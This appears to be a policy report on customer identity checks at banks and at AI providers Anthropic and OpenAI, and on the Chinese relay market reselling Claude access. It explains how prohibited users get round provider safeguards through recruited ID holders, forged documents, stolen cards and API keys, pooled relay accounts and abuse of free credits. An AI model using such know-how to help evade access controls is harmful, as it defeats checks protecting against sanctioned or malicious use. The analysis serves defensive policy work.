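### Banks that accept or reject but rarely ask more

The sanctions experiment excluded banks because approaching them deceptively is a crime in the relevant jurisdictions. In *Banking bad?*, a separate study of banks, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and requested accounts for them.

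Researchers set up 12 companies and approached about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Companies in Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. The others were from the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles, known for financial secrecy; Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, chosen for corruption risk; and Pakistan, chosen for terrorism risk. In their emails, the researchers gave expected annual revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. *Global Experiment*, a summary of the published article, reports that they sent more than 15,000 emails to banks.

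Banks responded only slightly to risk. They replied significantly less often to the terrorism-risk companies and refused them more often. They replied to companies from the two tax havens about as often as to low-risk ones, but were less likely to follow the identification rules with the tax-haven companies. When a client looked risky, banks tended to accept or reject it outright instead of asking more questions. That resembles de-risking more than the closer scrutiny the rules call for.

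About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a passport from any representative would have been enough. A reseller of AI access could similarly check the employee who opens an account without learning who owns the company.

Higher revenue made no measurable difference, so the banks do not seem to have been weighing profit against risk. Findley and colleagues suggest that the banks were following habits and standard procedures. This explanation may not hold for an existing client as valuable as Danske was to Deutsche Bank.

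### What the replies leave untested

The emails measure what a firm asks for at first contact. They may overstate failure, because an agent that asks for nothing in its first reply could still demand a passport before registering the company. They may also understate it, because a firm that asks for a passport might accept a forged one. The researchers supplied no documents, so they could not test whether anyone verified them. They also did not find out whether a bank would have opened the account or noticed suspicious payments later.

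In Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, Sharman describes a journalist from the US broadcaster NPR who went beyond inquiries and set up two companies in 2012. The firm in Belize followed the identification rule, while the one in Delaware supplied a company without asking questions. Two purchases are weak evidence about the wider market, but they match the pattern in the emails.

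Unanswered emails are harder to interpret, because if agents ignored them as suspicious, the controls worked better than the replies suggest. To check this, the researchers wrote under a new name to every agent that had never answered, asking only whether the firm was still in business and taking customers. More than 90 percent ignored that email too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

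In the international sample, emails from the terrorism-risk consultant went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than those from the ordinary consultant. That difference accounts for almost a quarter of the unanswered emails sent in his name.

The experiments also depended on deceiving people at work. In *Global Shell Games*, the researchers reply that answering took only three to five minutes, that they destroyed all information identifying the firms, and that an ethics board approved the study. They stopped before signing anything because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. They also argue that firms that break the rules would not admit it if asked directly. This is their most persuasive argument, because an agent that knew it was being tested would have had good reason to ask for a passport.

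### How much criminal money the controls stop

These experiments test one step in the system. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much criminal money the whole system stops. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his calculation, which divides the about $3 billion that authorities intercept each year by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds. Pol compares this with more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

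Earlier estimates were also low. interest.co.nz cites a 2011 United Nations figure of 0.2 percent worldwide and a 2016 Europol figure of 1.1 percent for Europe.

Pol describes the data as poorly validated. Nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, although halving his $3 trillion estimate would raise the rate only to 0.2 percent. A bigger problem is that the calculation counts only money that authorities confiscate, so it misses cases where a bank refuses a launderer who then gives up.

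Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports that Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter found no evidence of such deterrence. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, write that the US system "seems far from effective" but that its efficacy is hard to measure. The 0.1 percent figure is reasonable evidence that authorities recover very little, but it does not show that customer checks stop only one criminal payment in a thousand.

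### Test purchases of model access

A person turned away by a model provider needs only one careless reseller, just as the consultants needed only one careless agent. The provider's contract may require resellers to check their customers, but here too a written rule does not ensure that the checks happen. No published experiment appears to have tested whether resellers of AI models ask customers who they are.

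Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to a field experiment on who asks for identification. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, they registered with 20 resellers offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both, paid for access and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. The study tested the product rather than whether resellers asked for identification, as did *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit that looked for substituted models.

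The way Wu and colleagues chose resellers also limits what we can learn about identity checks from their purchases. They chose only services where individuals could register and pay by card or PayPal. This excluded resellers that accept only companies, which may have stricter checks than average, and resellers that take only cryptocurrency, which may have looser ones. All requests came from the United States, so the researchers were not posing as customers in a prohibited place.

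The study shows that researchers can test resellers by buying from them, and that one purchase is not enough. Repeating the tests 11 to 18 days later changed the verdict on whether the answers differed from the official model's for seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model.

An experiment on identity checks would need to vary the customer at random, as *Global Shell Games* did. It would also need to test legal prohibitions separately from the provider's own, because a reseller might turn away someone on the SDN List and still accept a Chinese-owned company that only the provider's terms exclude. A model provider could run such tests on its authorised resellers and compare what the test customer told the reseller with what reached the provider.

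## Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI ask most users for less identifying information than a bank would. An ordinary account requires contact details, and a paid plan also requires a payment method. Both companies ask some users for a passport or similar document, and they ask for the most information from people who want help with cybersecurity or biology that the models normally refuse to give. Both use Persona, a San Francisco company that checks documents and faces for other businesses.

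In late 2026 the main checks worked as follows.

| Check | Who faces it | What triggers it | Who processes the data | What failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's photo ID and selfie | Some Claude users and organisations | A flagged account, a request for certain capabilities or a routine check | Persona | More attempts, then a request to staff; a flagged user may lose the account |
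| OpenAI's organisation verification | Businesses and developers | A request for certain models, features or programmes | Persona, for at least some checks | No new access, but existing access continues |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security workers and their employers | An application | Persona for identity documents, Anthropic for other evidence | Ordinary models only; the applicant can reapply after seven days |
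| OpenAI's Daybreak | Security workers and their employers | An application | Persona for business checks, then OpenAI | Ordinary access only; support staff cannot override the result |
| OpenAI's biology programme | Research organisations | An application | OpenAI | Ordinary access only |

### Location, phone and payment

Both companies limit their services to supported countries. These limits are company terms, although they overlap with US embargoes in places such as Iran.

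A provider can learn a lot about a user without asking for an identity document. Under an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic collected a name, email address and phone number at sign-up, and payment details from anyone who bought something. It also received the device's time zone setting, mobile operator and IP address, and used the IP address to estimate the device's location.

Each of these signals is weak evidence alone. Entering a code sent to a phone number shows that the user can receive messages there, but the phone may be abroad or belong to someone else. A payment card suggests that a bank has identified the cardholder, but the cardholder may be paying for someone else. IP addresses can also mislead, as the brokers found. A provider could compare these signals and look more closely at an account with a Canadian card, a Canadian phone number and a device set to Moscow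 time, though some such accounts would belong to Canadians who are travelling.

### Anthropic's ID and selfie check

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Anthropic tells users in *Identity verification on Claude* that it may check their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

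The user needs an original, physical, government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences. Persona turns the selfie into a facial geometry template, a set of measurements of the face, and matches it against the document. Persona keeps the images on its own systems, where Anthropic's staff can view them, for example to review an appeal.

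A company spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, described a narrower check in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026), he said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but had not banned. Proving their identity gives these users a chance to keep their accounts. But the help page's list of triggers means that users who haven't been flagged could also face the check.

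A user who fails can try again several times and then ask Anthropic's staff to review the case. Anthropic can still ban users after they pass. In an earlier version of the help page, it listed under-18 use and "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. Both breach the company's terms even if the user's passport is genuine.

Organisations must supply their legal name, address and business registration number, along with the photo ID of the person applying. Unlike a US bank, Anthropic doesn't list owners among the details an organisation must have ready, although its terms exclude some companies because of who owns them. Anthropic could look up the owners in a public registry, where one exists.

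### OpenAI's organisation check

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization status, which developers needed for some advanced models (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). It has since extended verification to other products. OpenAI may require a business check, an identity check or both (OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*).

For the business check, an organisation gives its registered name, its address, an official identifier such as a tax number, and a description of what it does or how it will use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may compare these with official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". That probably includes sanctions screening, but OpenAI does not name the lists it uses.

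To pass OpenAI's identity check, an individual must show an ID from a supported country and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Someone who fails keeps the access they already had. OpenAI will not explain specific decisions, and nobody can override them manually.

OpenAI also sometimes asks ordinary users for ID to show that they are eligible for its services. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells them that the company cannot make exceptions.

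In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan said that OpenAI's method "focuses on individual organization verification—not individual user verification". A company with 500 engineers can therefore pass with one employee's passport. If the company sells a wrapper around OpenAI's models, all its customers also get access through that one passport check.

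IT Brew contrasts this with Microsoft, which ties access to a customer's staff accounts, and mentions that Google offers administrator controls for its Gemini app. These controls let the customer decide which of its employees can use a model. They help an honest company keep strangers out but do little against a dishonest company.

Google also sells Claude on its cloud platform, where Anthropic itself verifies customers for sensitive cybersecurity work. The customer links its Google Cloud project to an Anthropic account, applies through Anthropic's portal and turns on data sharing with Anthropic.

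### Verified access to cybersecurity help

A request to find and exploit a software flaw can come from a criminal or from someone the software's owner has hired to test it. The wording may be identical, so the provider has to consider who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI now relax some of their safeguards for people who prove that they do security work. The companies set these restrictions themselves, and an applicant who fails the check has usually broken no law.

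Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | What it permits | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, and writing the tools for them | Organisations | 75 |
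| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Every applicant goes through the identity or business check and describes their work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that it can verify independently. A testing firm might show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks. It reviews Specialized applications with the US government.

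After approval, organisations in the programme's Defense Access tier must replace their API keys (the codes that let software use their accounts) at least every seven days, so a leaked key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will not allow long-lived keys in that tier at all. Anthropic generally keeps programme participants' data to monitor for misuse. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

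Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, but the organisation's administrator chooses the other users, and Anthropic does not mention checking their passports. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user automatically. Applicants also self-report some of their safeguards, such as background checks on staff.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, launched in May 2026. OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Individuals can apply only for Blue, and Red is for organisations doing more advanced work. When a business applies, Persona checks the company. OpenAI then judges whether the applicant is suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Individuals go through a government ID check and other KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires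 hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its holder is present. The secret on the key cannot be copied to another device. OpenAI can withdraw approval from a user who removes the key or turns off the related account protection, and the user must then verify their identity again. The key requirement ties later sign-ins to a device the verified person registered, which a passport check alone doesn't do. It stops a thief who has only a password, but the verified person can still lend the key, or sign in and let someone else type.

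OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

### Customers of the verified customer

Both programmes restrict use by hidden end users who reach the models through resellers and wrappers. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from reselling access, passing on other people's requests or building Daybreak into a product for customers. It directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

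Anthropic's rules are more detailed. A security firm needs separate approval before it can use the programme for clients. In an approved "managed service", the firm's own staff use Claude and review the results, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw answers. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

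A customer of an outside platform built on Claude can still get verified access by linking their platform account to Anthropic and applying through Anthropic's online portal. This is similar to a US correspondent bank opening its own file on one of the Estonian branch's customers. It is probably the most direct answer to the problem of nested customers, but it only works for customers who want verified access enough to apply, and a prohibited user who is content with ordinary Claude has no reason to do so.

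Applicants using OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form must prove their identity, their institutional affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must name someone responsible for handling insider threats and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. False information on the form is a breach of contract.

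Anthropic blocked professional biology and drug-development questions on its Fable models while it set up an access programme with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as a route to advanced capabilities.

One case shows why affiliation is difficult to check remotely. Anthropic found requests reaching Claude through a platform that served many life-science researchers, including virologists with links to military institutions, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The researchers had also tried to hide the purpose of their work. Checking the platform's identity would not have revealed who they were, and checking the researchers might have shown that they were real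 scientists at real institutions, so Anthropic still had to judge what they were asking for.

### What a passport and a selfie prove

When a user passes a document check, the provider learns that someone resembling the photograph on an apparently genuine document was in front of the camera, and it can attach that person's name to the account. The provider cannot tell from the check who later sends requests through the account.

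The name helps a good deal in screening against the SDN List, because a full name and date of birth make it easier to tell a listed person from someone with a similar name. It helps less with an embargo, or with the company terms that exclude users in China, because those depend on where the passport holder is today, as Interactive Brokers discovered.

OpenAI's rule about supported countries causes some confusion because it applies to the country that issued the ID. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian ID made someone ineligible wherever they lived.

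People generally evade document checks either by forging or altering documents or by recruiting a real person, who passes the check with their own face and passport and then hands over the account. Both are long-established kinds of fraud against banks and other businesses that identify customers remotely. A better examination might detect a forgery, but it does not help against a recruited person, whose document is genuine and whose face matches it. In that case, the provider has to notice later that the account's activity does not fit its owner, as a bank does through customer due diligence.

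The companies' rules suggest that they expect both forgery and recruitment. OpenAI lists altered documents and mismatched selfies among the reasons for failure. It also allows only one account or organisation per person, so somebody who wants 200 verified accounts needs 200 people or 200 convincing forgeries. This limit matters most to operators who pool accounts. However, it is an inference that these rules are aimed at recruitment. Neither company's help pages give figures for how many forged documents it catches or how many verified accounts have been transferred to someone else.

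### Screening ten million accounts

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when prohibited users are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which (0.1 percent) belong to prohibited users. Its check catches 95 percent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

The test flags 9,500 prohibited accounts and misses 500. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,990,000 legitimate accounts, which is 99,900. Only about 9 percent of the 109,400 flagged accounts are prohibited. A provider that closed every flagged account would close more than ten legitimate accounts for each prohibited one.

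The provider could give flagged users a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, and close an account only if the user fails both. The second check would catch 95 percent of the 9,500 prohibited accounts, or 9,025, and wrongly fail 1 percent of the 99,900 legitimate ones, or 999. About 90 percent of closures would then be right. But the provider would miss 975 prohibited accounts instead of 500, because an account would stay open if it passed either check, as at Binance.

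The result depends heavily on assuming that the checks are independent. If the first check flags users who seem to connect from the wrong country and the second also tests location, a traveller may fail both. The table also includes a case where the second check wrongly fails 30 percent of the honest users flagged by the first. In the last row, the second check again rarely fails honest users, but half the prohibited users pass it by using recruited people or forged documents.

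| When the provider closes an account | Prohibited accounts closed | Legitimate accounts closed | Share of closures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the first check | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Fails both, with independent mistakes | 9,025 | 999 | 90% |
| Fails both, with overlapping mistakes | 9,025 | 29,970 | 23% |
| Fails both, but half the prohibited users defeat the second | 4,750 | 999 | 83% |

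A provider could easily misjudge the check in the last row. More than four in five closures are right, so the check would seem to work well to staff who review appeals, even though more than half the prohibited accounts remain open. The provider can count wrongful closures by investigating complaints, but it can't count the prohibited users who pass this way, because they don't complain.

These rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse, but the arithmetic supports asking for ID selectively. In this example, about 1.1 percent of users have to show a passport. Checking all 10 million users would expose far more people's documents, and at the same error rate the ID check alone would wrongly fail 99,900 honest users.

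If 10 percent of the 99,900 wrongly flagged users cannot or will not show a suitable document at the second check, 9,990 of them lose their accounts, slightly more than the number of prohibited accounts the provider closes.

### Faces, vendors and missing papers

Anthropic's check drew more public criticism than OpenAI's when Anthropic updated its privacy policy, effective July 8, 2026. The policy now covers ID images, selfies and facial geometry templates. Anthropic explains in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that the changes apply only to its consumer plans. Some people linked the update to the government's order of June 12, but Shihipar denied a connection. A copy archived by ConductAtlas supports his denial, because it gives the publication date as June 8, four days before the order.

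Sharing a face scan is riskier than sharing a password because people cannot change their faces after a leak. Illinois law treats facial geometry as biometric data and sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting it without proper consent. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under that law. Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs, does not train models on the data and does not share it for marketing.

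CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* found that the policy gives no specific retention period for documents, selfies or templates. The earlier version of the help page included a promise that Persona would delete data within limits set by Anthropic. The newer version omits that promise, though the limits may still apply.

Critics also object to Persona itself. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users protested. The Next Web also describes a security incident in which about 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a US government-authorised server, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said that Thiel has no seat on the board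 and no part in the company's operations. This answers the concern about his influence, but not concerns about how securely Persona stores passports.

Both companies require a physical, unexpired document, which excludes anyone whose passport has lapsed or whose only ID is on a phone. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer on OpenAI's forum also reported that the system rejected a Taiwanese ID because it was in Chinese and the account was in English, and then didn't allow a second attempt. OpenAI says that people who fail the check generally keep their existing access. That protects someone who wants to try a new model, but it does little for a developer whose work depends on one.

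OpenAI admitted that a technical fault in its verification process had caused some individuals to lose Daybreak Blue access, apologised and invited them to reapply. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new check found them ineligible and that support staff could not restore the earlier result. A rule against manual overrides protects staff from being talked into an exception, but these cases show that it can also leave the company unable to correct an error. They are two users' own accounts, so they do not show how common such problems are.

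The loss of anonymity is harder to fix with better technology. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and some live under governments that punish political questions. Once users verify their identity, the provider can connect those conversations to their legal names. Anthropic says it will not share identity data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners except in response to valid legal process, so a court could still obtain it. The privacy policy says users may "choose" to verify, but those whose accounts Anthropic has flagged may lose them if they decline. Anthropic responds that responsible use of powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it", and that few people will face the check.

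## The market in resold Claude access in China

People in China who cannot open a Claude account, or would rather not show a passport to get one, can pay a relay to send their requests through accounts that other people opened. The customers include students, professors, programmers and companies, and many pay far less than Anthropic's official prices.

An ordinary programmer in China who buys access this way breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but generally not US sanctions. Descriptions of the market often confuse the two. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government. The government banned them only during the 18 days of the June export order, and only from two models. Other parts of the trade, such as opening accounts with stolen payment cards, are crimes regardless of who the customer is.

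### The path of a request

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the market in detail. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on informal conversations, desk research and public discussion among Chinese developers. Tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to measure and charge for use.

Suppose a programmer in Chengdu wants to use Claude to fix a bug. The programmer pays a relay in yuan through a Chinese payment app, and a coding tool on the programmer's side sends the request to the relay's server outside China. The relay picks an account from its pool and forwards the request to Anthropic under that account. It then passes Claude's answer back and deducts the cost from the programmer's balance.

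Anthropic receives the full text of each request, but the name, payment details and network address it sees belong to the pooled account and the relay. Dozens of people may share an account, and each person's requests may be spread over many accounts. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns that this mixing of traffic can make malicious activity hard to detect.

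The relay labels the text it returns as Claude's, but the programmer has no easy way to check which model wrote it.

Claude runs on systems that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic can refuse any request, so Qian overstates the relay operator's role in arguing that it, and not the US provider, controls "inference" (running the model to produce an answer) for these users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, its safety software blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. The investigation that followed led to the platform for life scientists described in the previous section. Its developers used Claude through resellers, but Anthropic could judge their requests without knowing who they were. The developers then began using a competitor's model for the requests that Claude would refuse.

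### Account suppliers, relays and secondary resellers

According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants handle only one or two stages. The table lists the main roles and what each stands to gain or lose when Anthropic bans an account. The last column is an inference from the participants' incentives.

| Role | What it supplies | What a ban means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Account supplier | Accounts opened in bulk or bought from others | A chance to sell a replacement |
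| Identity intermediary | Foreign phone numbers, and ways past document checks | More business, if the replacement faces a check |
| Payment intermediary | Cards that work outside China | More business, if the old card no longer works |
| Relay operator | A server, a pool of accounts and billing in yuan | A lost account and an interrupted service |
| Secondary reseller | Small packages of a relay's access, advertised to individuals | Complaints until the relay recovers |
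| End user | Money, and the text of every request | A wait, or a switch to another relay |

When Anthropic bans an account, the relay operator has to buy a replacement, which gives the account supplier another sale. Even if Anthropic shuts down a relay completely, its suppliers and customers can do business with the next one.

The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. A ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), reports some of the article's other findings. Some suppliers open accounts with email addresses and identity data left over from earlier cryptocurrency or e-commerce businesses. Separate businesses replace banned accounts within 24 hours. By a rough estimate, there may be anywhere from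 thousands to tens of thousands of resellers.

The columnist discloses a conflict of interest in being a marketing partner of the Chinese AI developer MiniMax. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of running a relay through a separate company that did not reveal its connection to MiniMax.

Payment intermediaries rely partly on cards that customers top up with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist, which found that some card companies asked for no identity information or failed to verify it, and that some advertised this as an advantage. The cards can carry a Visa or Mastercard logo, so a model provider that accepts one can't be sure that a bank has identified the holder. Some card companies do limit payments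 to certain merchants.

The sponsors of the software that relays use are separate evidence of this division of labour. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports research by Team Cymru, a company that sells information about internet threats, which found that most relays run versions of the same freely published program. The program's public page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen of them sell access to models through relays, seven sell connections through household internet addresses, and two sell accounts for AI services.

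### How relays undercut Anthropic

Qian found that relays usually charge about one yuan for use that Anthropic prices at one dollar. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, or 86 percent off. She puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent.

Some of the resold access comes from Anthropic's own offers. New accounts have come with a $5 credit, which a relay could resell for about 70 cents at the price above. Collecting credits is therefore profitable only if each account costs the relay less than that, so a check that added a dollar per account would end the practice.

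Anthropic charges a flat monthly price for subscriptions, and a heavy user can get far more use from one than the same money would buy through the API. If a $200 subscription hypothetically allowed use that would cost $2,000 through the API, a relay that divided it among many customers at 14 cents per dollar of API usage would collect $280 and keep $80 after paying for the subscription. Qian also lists reselling other people's unused allowances and misusing discounts for students and companies.

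Stolen access costs a relay almost nothing because someone else pays for it. According to Anthropic, the relays that serve Chinese AI labs create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The programmer Simon Willison also lists chargebacks, in which a buyer uses the service and then reverses the card payment, and requests sent through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen.

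A relay can also profit at its customers' expense by answering with a cheaper model under Claude's name or billing for more tokens than the customer used. Some of the extra charges may be unintentional. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which matters to programmers because coding tools resend much of the same material with each request. When a relay moves a customer from one account to another, the customer loses that discount. If this tripled the number of full-price tokens, a programmer paying 14 percent of the list price per token would pay 42 percent of the official cost of the same work.

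Finally, the relay can keep every request and answer. A programmer's log is useful for training other models because it contains real engineering problems and Claude's solutions to them. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access is merely a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. In May, Qian considered systematic sales of logs unverified. In September, Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs had bought conversations from resellers, including relay operators who had often saved them without their users' knowledge. 안 names the Chinese company SenseTime as one buyer.

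The evidence for these practices varies a good deal.

| Source of the low price | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Free credits | Qian reports it from public discussion; Team Cymru also found account sellers exploiting promotional offers |
| Shared subscriptions | Qian reports it; the main relay program includes a feature for it |
| Stolen cards and keys | Anthropic says it has found both; their share of the supply is unknown |
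| Substituted models | Researchers have measured it at a few resellers, for models other than Claude |
| Inflated token counts | Alleged; hard to distinguish from the effect of switching accounts |
| Sale of users' logs | Anthropic says it happens; how often, and at what price, is unknown |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see relays, and its statement does not show that relays fund their lowest prices by selling logs. A relay that runs on shared subscriptions could charge 14 cents on the dollar without selling anything else.

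### Which model answers

The evidence on substitution comes from *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the University of Waterloo. The researchers identified 17 relay services but tested only three in depth, between September and December 2025, though Qian and 안 both describe the study as an audit of 17. Through each of the three, they bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but did not test Claude.

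The best-known result concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 83.82 percent on questions based on US medical licensing exams through Google's own API but averaged about 37 percent through the three resellers. The researchers also "fingerprinted" the resellers' models by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. All three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers suspect that the resellers were using the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. Qian, however, cites the low scores as an example of model swapping.

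The fingerprint test gave better evidence of swapping, with 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83 percent) failing it. On servers where the researchers knew the true model, the test wrongly failed genuine models 3 percent of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 combinations would have failed on average if all had been genuine.

Resellers that substituted another model did not always offer a discount. One charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but the answers resembled those of a small, free Chinese model. It also charged about seven times the official price for another model. Across the 24 combinations, a higher price did not predict answers closer to the official ones, so customers could not protect themselves by avoiding the cheapest offers.

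These results show that some resellers cheat, but not how often a buyer of cheap Claude access gets another model. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, and resellers with fewer customers may behave better or worse.

### Counting relays and their customers

Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays and confirmed 10,867 in eight days, a total that later grew to more than 80,000, according to Markovic. More than 99 percent of the initial 10,867 ran the program mentioned above or its predecessor. That suggests the scan identified relays by their software, in which case it would have missed relays built differently.

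One business can run many servers, so a count of more than 80,000 servers is compatible with The Information's estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of resellers. The researchers may have found relays that already existed, so the rise from 10,867 doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold.

The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks. No hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so nearly nine in ten would still be running if the largest host removed all of its relays.

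Team Cymru also measured traffic in one group of relays on rented US servers. More than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in the group. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. Seventeen relays that connected directly to Anthropic's API sent it about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4 gigabytes.

The researchers could not read any of this traffic. They thought the large volume sent to Anthropic could fit large-scale automated querying, but could not tell whether it involved distillation. Ordinary programming could produce the same imbalance between data sent and received, since coding tools send long files and conversation histories with each request and may get back only a few changed lines.

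Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins. The headline of 方 (2026), *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, gives the figure as 40 percent of transactions, but the survey counted services. The share of transactions could be very different if most customers of those services pay with an ordinary payment app. Even a random sample of 100 services would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

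Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after a new US model comes out. Users may be rushing to try the model, but Chainalysis acknowledges that its data cannot confirm the cause.

Team Cymru and Chainalysis both sell products that customers will want more if they think the threat is large, so independent counts would be useful. However, Team Cymru has given the affected AI companies the relays' addresses, which they can compare with their own records.

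None of these figures shows how many people use relays. *Real Money, Fake Models* comes closest, but only for a small group of academics. It examined papers accepted by two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code used a model through an API. Twenty-one of them, or 23 percent, used at least one unofficial reseller. The figure covers all countries and all model developers, so it is not an estimate for Claude or for China.

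### How soon a ban has to come

Suppose a replacement account costs a relay $30 and earns it $10 a day. The relay breaks even after three days, so it loses money if the account is banned sooner, while a later ban only reduces its profit. Its overall profit depends on how long its accounts last on average, as the last row of this table shows.

| How long accounts last | Average life | Earnings per account | Profit per account |
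|---|---|---|---|
| All last 2 days | 2 days | $20 | −$10 |
| All last 3 days | 3 days | $30 | $0 |
| All last 10 days | 10 days | $100 | $70 |
| 90 percent last 1 day, 10 percent last 30 | 3.9 days | $39 | $9 |

In the last case, Anthropic catches nine in ten accounts within a day, but the relay still makes money because revenue from the few that last a month covers the cost of the rest.

If an identity check raises the cost of an account to $60, the relay needs an average of six days to break even, and in the last case it loses $21 per account. The check may therefore make bans more effective even if prohibited users can pay to pass it.

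The relay could respond by charging more. If it doubled its prices and kept its customers, the $30 account would earn $20 a day and pay for itself in a day and a half. A relay that sells at 14 percent of the list price would still be charging only 28 percent. It could also charge more than Anthropic does, since people in China cannot buy from Anthropic. The most it could charge probably depends on how much better its customers think Claude is than a cheap Chinese model.

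All these amounts are invented. The real cost of a replacement account, its daily earnings and how long it typically lasts are not public, and neither is the share of relay accounts that Anthropic detects. Slightly more evidence exists on how quickly operators recover. Qian says they take hours, and The Information reported that they take up to a day. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down its relays, the operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

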